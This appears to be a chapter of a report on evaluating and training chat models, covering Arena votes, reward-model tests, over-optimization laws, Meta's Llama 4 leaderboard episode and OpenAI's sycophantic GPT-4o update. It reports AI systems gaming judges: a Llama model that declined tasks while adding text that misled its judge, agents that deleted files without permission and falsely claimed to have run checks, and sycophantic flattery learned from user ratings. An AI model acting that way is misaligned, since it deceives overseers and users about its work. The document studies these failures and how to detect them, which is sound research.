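They began with two kinds of cheap test. One used 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 models, and checked both whether a reward model agreed with each vote and whether it put the 20 models in the same order as the voters did. The other used 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from the same model. A program had already marked each answer right or wrong. In a simple version of this test, the reward model sees one right and one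 wrong answer and should score the right one higher. In a harder version, it picks its favourite among K answers, and its score is the share of prompts on which

s* = the answer with the highest reward among s₁, …, s_K

is correct. A larger K makes it more likely that a right answer is available, but also that some wrong answer happens to appeal to the reward model.

Frick and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred answer in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. The team used direct preference optimization to train nine chat models, changing only the choice of pairs. The nine models ran on Arena under neutral names for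 six days in September 2024. Together with three unmodified Llama models, they received 12,190 votes. The Arena scores have error bars of about ±10.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama 3.1 8B)* | – | 1178 |
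| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

The best reward model gained 38 points, enough to win 55% of battles against the original. Four of the nine reward models gained nothing, including Nemotron, by far the largest. With style control, the best gain falls from 38 points to 32, so differences in length and formatting explain only a small part of the gain. Four of the paper's authors also helped build Athene, which took the first two places. This is unlikely to have affected the votes, because the voters didn't know which model was which.

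Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor of the final score. Overall, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the results after training. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged a reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak, which is a form of the over-optimization that the next section describes.

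How well a judge ranked the 20 models predicted almost nothing about its usefulness in training. This limits what a team can conclude from a figure such as AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Arena. A judge can rank models well because its errors on individual answers average out over many prompts. In training, the model learns from each of those errors, so a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may still be a poor source of training data.

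Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, were negatively correlated with the outcome. But the researchers had picked popular reward models that already did well on it, and a benchmark often loses its predictive power when all the models being compared score well.

The correctness tests are weaker predictors than they look. The correlation between the table's two columns, calculated from the rounded figures, is about 0.6, and it drops to nearly zero without Athene 70B and Skywork 27B. The headline correlation of 0.77 also calls for caution. With nine reward models, its error range is about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and categories before naming the best ones. They also note that they tested one base model and one training method, and that reinforcement learning might need different qualities in a reward model.

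A more basic limit is that the experiment again measured the final outcome by votes. It shows that a reward model whose scores match Arena users' votes tends to produce a chat model that those users like. It can't show that the chat model has more knowledge or makes fewer mistakes. To check that, a team would also have to run tests like those in SOS-Bench on the trained models.

The paper reports how often model judges prefer the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's instructions, which tell the judge to write its own answer first, and 59% of the time with AlpacaEval's. It scored 86% on maths but 54% on code, which is hardly better than guessing.

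### One ranking for many users

Even if the votes are sound and the new version really is more popular, it could still be worse for many of the people who use it, since an overall ranking averages over different tastes. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, from a public dataset of 13,383 users. They compared each one with the overall ranking, counting only models that the user had voted on.

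Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings in two ways. With Elo ratings, the average correlation between a user's personal ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43. With Bradley-Terry strengths, which Arena now uses, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

There are too few votes to support that conclusion. The average user in the study wrote 59 different prompts. If each prompt led to one vote, each model in a dataset of 20 would appear in about six of that user's battles. A model that should win 64% of its battles will win three or fewer of six about 37% of the time, so personal rankings would look very different even if all 115 people had exactly the same taste. Sparse data distorts Bradley-Terry ratings more than Elo ratings. A model that wins its only battle gets an extremely high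 Bradley-Terry strength, while its Elo rating moves only a little from its starting value. That could explain why the same votes give 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by the other. The study's explanation is that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences.

Splitting each user's votes in half would help decide between these explanations. If the two halves produced similar rankings that differed from the overall one, the differences would reflect taste. If the halves disagreed with each other as much as with the overall ranking, the differences would be mostly noise. The published confidence intervals don't answer this, because they describe uncertainty about the average correlation across users.

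The researchers also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and writing style of a user's prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error than giving everyone the average ranking for Elo, and 12% less for Bradley-Terry. This is some evidence of real differences between people, but the test group had only 18 users, and the researchers used results from those same users to choose the design of their prediction models. A developer with a specific audience, such as lawyers or schoolchildren, would learn more by collecting a few thousand votes from that audience.

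### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In the blog post reporting this figure, the company compares the leaderboard to a supermarket tabloid and claims that voters skim for two seconds before choosing.

The post describes two of the votes. In one, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene and beat an answer that placed it correctly. In the other, the winner claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, though the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. Anyone could have checked the second claim with a little arithmetic.

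Two clear mistakes don't show how common such mistakes are, and the post leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the 52%. It doesn't say how Surge chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, how Surge counted ties, or how often two reviewers agreed. If the votes came from battles between similar models, even careful readers would often disagree. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because paid, trained raters are the obvious alternative to Arena's volunteers.

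The figure looks high compared with Frick and colleagues' sample, in which GPT-4o, given Arena-Hard's instructions, disagreed with 32% of Arena votes, excluding ties. Surge's reviewers may have disagreed more because they checked facts, while GPT-4o favors some of the same stylistic features as voters. The sample they reviewed may also have been unusual, or they may have counted ties as disagreements.

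A ranking can be right even when many of the votes are bad. Suppose careful readers would prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and half of all voters click at random. A then wins 55% of the votes. Its lead is smaller, but more votes will confirm it. The order changes only if the careless voters consistently lean toward B, for example because its answers look more confident. An audit could test this by counting how often each model benefits from a vote that reviewers reject. Surge's 52% combines random and systematic errors.

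A post-training team can run a better audit on its own data at modest cost. The team would sample votes at random, hide the models' names and the original verdicts, have at least two people who know the subject judge each pair, and report how often these experts agree with each other. That rate is the baseline for judging how often they agree with the voters.

### What votes add to fixed tests

None of the fixed tests could replace votes entirely. SOS-Bench, for example, contains no request for a wedding speech or for advice on a quarrel with a neighbour. If a training change makes a model more tactful or a better storyteller, the gain may appear only in people's preferences.

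Votes also come from requests that people actually make. Arena reported that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and 700 million conversations. In Frick and colleagues' sample of votes, only 55% of the prompts were in English, and the rest were in more than 120 other languages. Feuer and colleagues list languages other than English as a gap in their own work.

Fixed benchmark questions can also end up in training data once they are public, and a model may then score well from memory. Frick and colleagues can replace their set of votes with a fresh sample whenever they like, which also brings in newer models and kinds of request.

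Real prompts may matter less when the judge is a model. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's carefully filtered prompts with questions from discussion forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. They suggest that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject of the question. People may respond differently, since someone who needed the answer can notice that it doesn't help.

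In July 2026 Arena added AutoEval scores to its site, which are predicted ratings for new models that haven't yet collected enough human votes. A team that uses Arena to check its own model judge should make sure it isn't comparing one automatic prediction with another.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Since July 2026, Arena has also let users of its text and search rankings switch on an adjustment for factual accuracy. Arena says votes may not reflect whether an answer is true, because checking claims by hand is slow.

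The method starts with a random sample of battles. Software extracts the individual claims from both answers and keeps those that a web search could settle. "The current US president is 82 years old" counts, while "the president is doing a good job" doesn't. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. If p_A and p_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the result of the factual contest is

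y = σ( (p_A − p_B) / T ),

where T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. A y of 0.5 is a tie, and a value near 1 is a clear win for A.

Some answers contain no claims to check. If only one of the two answers makes claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false overall. A model therefore never loses on this measure by declining to answer, although it will probably lose the human vote.

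Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry strengths to both kinds of result by minimizing, in outline,

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factual contests).

The weight w is 25% by default, which Arena considers enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top of the ranking. This number is a judgment about how much accuracy should count, and data can't determine it.

By the time of the announcement, Arena had checked more than two million claims. In the text ranking, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and Arena rated 87% of them true. If every claim were equally likely to be false, independently of the others, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely lower. Some of the claims rated false will also be mistakes by the checker. Accuracy was highest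 in maths and lowest on legal and government questions.

Models' preference scores had a weak positive correlation with their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Human preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. For several developers, Arena scores rose for a year or more while factual accuracy improved little or not at all.

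This is more direct evidence than style control can provide. Correcting for style removes the effect of bold type whether or not the bold type hid an error, while the factuality ranking measures the errors themselves. But the checkers are AI systems, and although Arena calibrated them on verified examples, the announcement doesn't give their error rate. Averaging over claims also lets minor true claims offset a serious mistake. An answer that gets the main point wrong and adds nine true background facts scores 0.9, while one that contains only the wrong point scores 0. Training against this measure might produce a model that pads its answers with safe facts. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not always match what people find useful.

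### Arena's measures of how agents behave

Checking an answer is even harder when the model has used tools. Arena launched a ranking of agents in June 2026 because people were using agents for longer and more complex tasks. In October it added the Alignment Index, which compares the behavior of 27 models in 90,000 real sessions. Arena places Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol near the top, and reports that newer generations do better than older ones. But leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

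A user who reads only the final message can't detect either failure. If an agent reports that all tests passed, an honest report and an invented one may be identical, so even a careful voter would rate them equally. Training on such votes would reward the model equally whether or not it ran the tests. Detecting these failures requires inspecting the record of what the agent did, and with 90,000 sessions, software will do most of that inspection.

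These measures are new and still changing. On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) announced updated signals and definitions for its agent ranking, together with a new Agent Arena Index, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable. Changes in rare failures are also hard to measure. With an average of about 3,300 sessions per model, a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions would appear about three times, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to tell whether the next version has it less often.

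## Training a model against a judge or against user votes

Training a model on a judge's scores is riskier than using them to rank variants, because a judge can rank finished models well and still provide a poor training signal, as Frick and colleagues' experiment suggests. Training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, and enough of it can lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

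### The curve of over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive because it requires new human labels at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

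They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite, while the language model itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model. To compare results at different stages, the researchers used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

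best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n gives the best answers at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and choosing from many more makes the result worse. The proxy's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

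Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

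How far a team can safely optimize therefore depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Arena prompts. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

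√min(log M, K).

A sensible K therefore grows with log M. A smaller K forgoes some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The formula fitted the experiments closely. It implies that the benefit of extra labels grows slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 25%.

Using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why optimizing a score can raise it more than it raises quality. One is random error. If the score equals quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Such noise shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss. A loss can occur when the model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been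 better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case lengthening an answer doesn't improve it. Finally, a model may manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought their own models too weak for this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

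### Longer answers as the easiest gain

In early work on open models, much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained LLaMA 7B models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from StackExchange, and computer-generated dialogues (RLCD). It grouped the models' answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band, where length is nearly constant.

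They then repeated the training without a reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length. The last two columns show win rates, estimated by model judges, against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
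| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Reward models trained on thousands of preference comparisons improved these win rates barely more than a target length did. The model judges' own preference for length may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length did nearly as well as the one trained with the reward model, though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length worked better because the penalty on drift discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

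None of the methods tested for stopping the growth in length worked on all three datasets. Rescaling the rewards during training cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no loss of quality, but made answers worse on the other two datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three. Balancing the WebGPT data so that the preferred answer was no longer usually the longer one removed the reward model's preference for length. But the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, which suggests that it had learned little besides length.

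Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but too much of it can also lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits this family of methods when quality is measured by GPT-4 win rates. A length correction in the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

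### Similar judges with opposite results

The reward models in these studies scored answers without explaining the scores. Newer judges can reason for hundreds of tokens before giving a score, and they do better on fixed tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested whether they are also better to train against. Their reference judge, which had the same role as Gao and colleagues' gold model, was OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. It scored answers from 0 to 9, mainly on how closely they followed the user's instruction.

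Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these marks. Some judges learned to give a mark immediately. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and were then trained by reinforcement learning to give marks close to gpt-oss-120b's. The team measured agreement with the reference judge on 738 answers, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

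Finally, they trained chat models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 prompts not used in training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's marks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | low |
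| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | high |

A team choosing a judge by its agreement would have picked the 14B judge with criteria, and the chat models trained against it would have received low marks from the reference judge. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the five, but the models trained against it got high marks. This difference wasn't visible in the training judges' own scores, which ended up close to 9 points for nearly all the chat models.

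A larger judge without reasoning delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty on drift didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14B judge. More reasoning helped. The fall was steeper with an 8B judge that used about 40 tokens of reasoning per answer than with one that used 200, and the best results came from a judge that used nearly 1,000.

### High marks for useless answers

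When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked, even though the reference judge's scores had made reasoning judges look like a solution. One prompt requested an essay of at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The model declined to write it and added text that misled the judge about whether this was appropriate. The reference judge gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers found the same approach throughout the roughly 100 answers they read.

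The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to get high scores, because a preliminary experiment had produced some. Rewriting the instructions to describe the new pattern didn't help. The model's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect if it found a trick and then used it everywhere.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model scored 89.6%. A second Llama model, trained against an 8B judge that compares pairs of answers, learned a related deception and did well on hard prompts too. These scores include a correction for style:

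| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the 4B scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Without the style correction, the second Llama model scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model on the list. The correction lowered its scores by 8 to 11 points, but the model still ranked second because the deception depends on what the text claims rather than on its length or formatting. Even answers with no useful content can score highly with automatic judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that giving the same response to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

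Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective, but their results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A small judge that imitates the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, may also pick up its errors, so both rate the same bad answers highly. A judge trained without that reasoning probably makes different errors, so gpt-oss-120b can detect the bad answers that exploit them. If so, the imitation only hid the failure from the reference judge and didn't make the training safer.

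The experiment has some limits. The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The judge there, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it remains open whether a judge from another developer would have been deceived. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because its results are easier to reproduce. They also collected no human votes, though a user who had asked for an essay would probably not have been satisfied. Still, an 8B model found by trial and error the kind of manipulation that Gao and colleagues had expected only from more capable systems.

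### The compute spent on judging

A reasoning judge has to score every answer the chat model writes in training, so judging can take as much computing as the rest of the training. Liu and colleagues trained each chat model on four servers with eight Nvidia A100 processors each, and ran the reasoning judge on four more. The full 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so judging used about 3,840 processor-hours, half of the total.

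The judge's own reinforcement-learning stage took another 640 to 1,280 processor-hours, depending on the number of steps. Pairwise judging takes more computation than scoring each answer separately, because eight answers to a prompt require eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. On the same hardware, training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with the judge that scored answers separately.

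The check that exposed the problem was much cheaper. One person can read 100 answers in an afternoon.

### Training on users' reactions

A developer with a popular product can train on feedback from its users instead of a judge's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta researchers trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Users give one to only about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with user retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

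The reward model worked very well for ranking finished models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly for Love reactions.

Han and colleagues then used the score to train Llama 3 70B, alongside rewards for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on predicted reactions raised the reaction rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. They also report that optimizing too strongly for the reward made the model repeat affectionate goodbyes. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one.

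Both trained versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version without the new reward. The higher-weight version gained 28% but lost more helpfulness than the other, although the paper's introduction claims a gain of up to 28% with helpfulness and safety maintained.

Predicted and actual reactions rose together here, so the reward model had done its task. But a heart is only loosely related to how useful an answer is. Gao and colleagues had said that the main thing their experiment couldn't measure was this kind of mismatch between what people label as good and what they really want. Collecting more reactions would make the predictions more accurate but wouldn't remove the mismatch.

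### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

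OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

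OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures. It didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy to check this. It released the update because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

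The user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to OpenAI, such tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so good thumbs ratings in the test mostly showed that the training had worked as intended. Ratings given right after an answer, like arena votes, also can't reflect what happens when the user acts on the advice.

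OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or flaws in personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, release some updates to volunteers first, and announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several personalities.

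### How to notice the failure

Developers can do some of the work of checking a judge before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small model on maths problems, using model judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. A judge's accuracy on the model's ordinary answers did not predict whether the model would learn to exploit it. A better predictor was how often the starting model produced a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it once in 100,000 answers. Training is less likely to reinforce that kind than another kind that the judge accepts 30% of the time and the model writes once in 50 answers.

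The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the kind of answer with the highest product always took over first. The exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model produced few correct answers that could earn a reward. Measuring how often the model produced each kind of answer took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the number in a training run. But Lyu and colleagues had taught the model to produce the bad answers, because it rarely did so on its own. The audit also covers only weaknesses that someone has thought to list.

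During training, a second judge can score the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. This divergence appeared in all of Liu and colleagues' runs with non-reasoning judges. The second judge should come from a different model family and have had no part in training the first, unlike gpt-oss-120b in their study. Liu and colleagues recommend combining several judges and instructions, and training judges on examples of deceptive answers.

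The team can also use the second judge's marks to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that quality will peak but not where, so a team needs to save the model at regular intervals and keep the version that the second judge marks highest. Fresh preference data can move the peak further out. If a team divides its training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a final gold score that is higher by β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and did not test it. Stopping early doesn't help if the model's answers fool both judges, because the second judge's marks never fall. In that case, a sudden jump in marks after a long period of slow progress is a reason to look at the answers.

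People should read some answers in any case. If 5% of answers show a problem, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one answer in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 6%. In Liu and colleagues' Llama model, the problem was so common that ten answers would have been enough. Flattery is harder to spot than a missing essay because each answer may look acceptable by itself. Reading the old and new models' answers to the same prompts side by side makes a change in tone easier to see.

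Held-out tests can measure problems that readers only suspect. Maths questions with known answers would expose a model that has stopped attempting its tasks. To test for sycophancy, a team could ask a factual question, ask it again with the user stating a wrong belief, and count how often the model changes a correct answer. These tests give independent evidence only while the team doesn't optimize for them. If the team keeps retraining until a variant passes, the tests become part of the training target, and an AI agent that runs hundreds of experiments would reach that point sooner. The team can reduce this risk by keeping one set of tests out of the experiments and running it only once, before release.

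## Private testing and selective submission on a public leaderboard

A public arena could serve as a team's held-out final test, since strangers write the requests and cast the votes, but only if the team enters one finished model and accepts the result. Arena lets a developer test several unreleased versions under aliases, see their scores in private and then release whichever it chooses. The practice became controversial in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4.

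### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model. Willison's *llama 4* reproduces the launch post by Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, which mentions "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth with 1307 points under style control. The drop in rank is more informative than the drop in points, because style control shifts other models' scores too.

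People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one on Arena. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, compared the two models' answers and found that they weren't close. Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* gives the same rank and identifies the model as Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. If the two versions share a pretrained model, as their names suggest, the 30-place gap between them comes from post-training alone. Readers couldn't have detected the difference from the style-controlled ranking, which still put the experimental version in the top five.

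Meta said it had tuned the submitted version for conversation, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on Arena. According to heise online, Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on benchmark data. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to hosting services that needed several days to set the model up properly, but that doesn't explain why Arena had a different version.

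In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its rules. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of problems with AI systems, Meta hadn't explicitly broken the rules in force at the time.

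Meta at least partly disclosed the model's status, since the launch post called it experimental. *Llama 4*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, objected mainly that Meta never released the model behind its best-known result. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models' documentation, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results in Meta's technical description.

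### Counting the private variants

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* claimed that Meta had tested many more versions. Singh and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the AI company Cohere, several universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere has an interest in the result because its language models compete on Arena. They disclose in the paper that they relied on Cohere's own submissions and on data that Arena shares with developers. In their conference slides, they add that they learned of private testing through this experience.

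The study combines about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with old copies of the leaderboard. None of these records include private tests. To find those, the researchers ran a script that started about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, 5,864 in total. The script first asked both models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script's votes shouldn't have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

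The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 4 from Cohere, which had submitted its variants for the study. Several other developers had one or two. It also found 14 models from unidentified makers. A smaller crawl of Arena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models on requests with images, found 16 more variants from Meta. No academic laboratory had any private variants.

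Asking a model who made it isn't a fully reliable way to identify its developer. Arena was testing routers, programs that pass each request to one of several models, and these said they were ChatGPT or a Google model. The researchers recognized them by their aliases. Evidence for some of the Meta variants is also thin. Seven of the 27, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 identifying answers between them, while a variant called kronus gave 73. Still, Arena didn't dispute the count in its published reply.

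Llama 4 was a family of models, so the 27 private variants were not necessarily all candidates for Maverick's place on the leaderboard. The abstract of the NeurIPS version no longer names Meta and refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 private variants before making public one model, which ranked second. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they had to estimate how much a developer gains by choosing among them.

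### What the best of several gains by luck

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model. Each copy's score is the model's true strength plus a random error, and the highest score will usually be too high. For a model that meets opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its score after n votes is about

347 / √n Arena points.

The standard error of a model's score is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest score among N identical copies of a model exceeds the model's true strength, on average, by the standard error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

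| Identical copies | Expected maximum | Gain after 1,200 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
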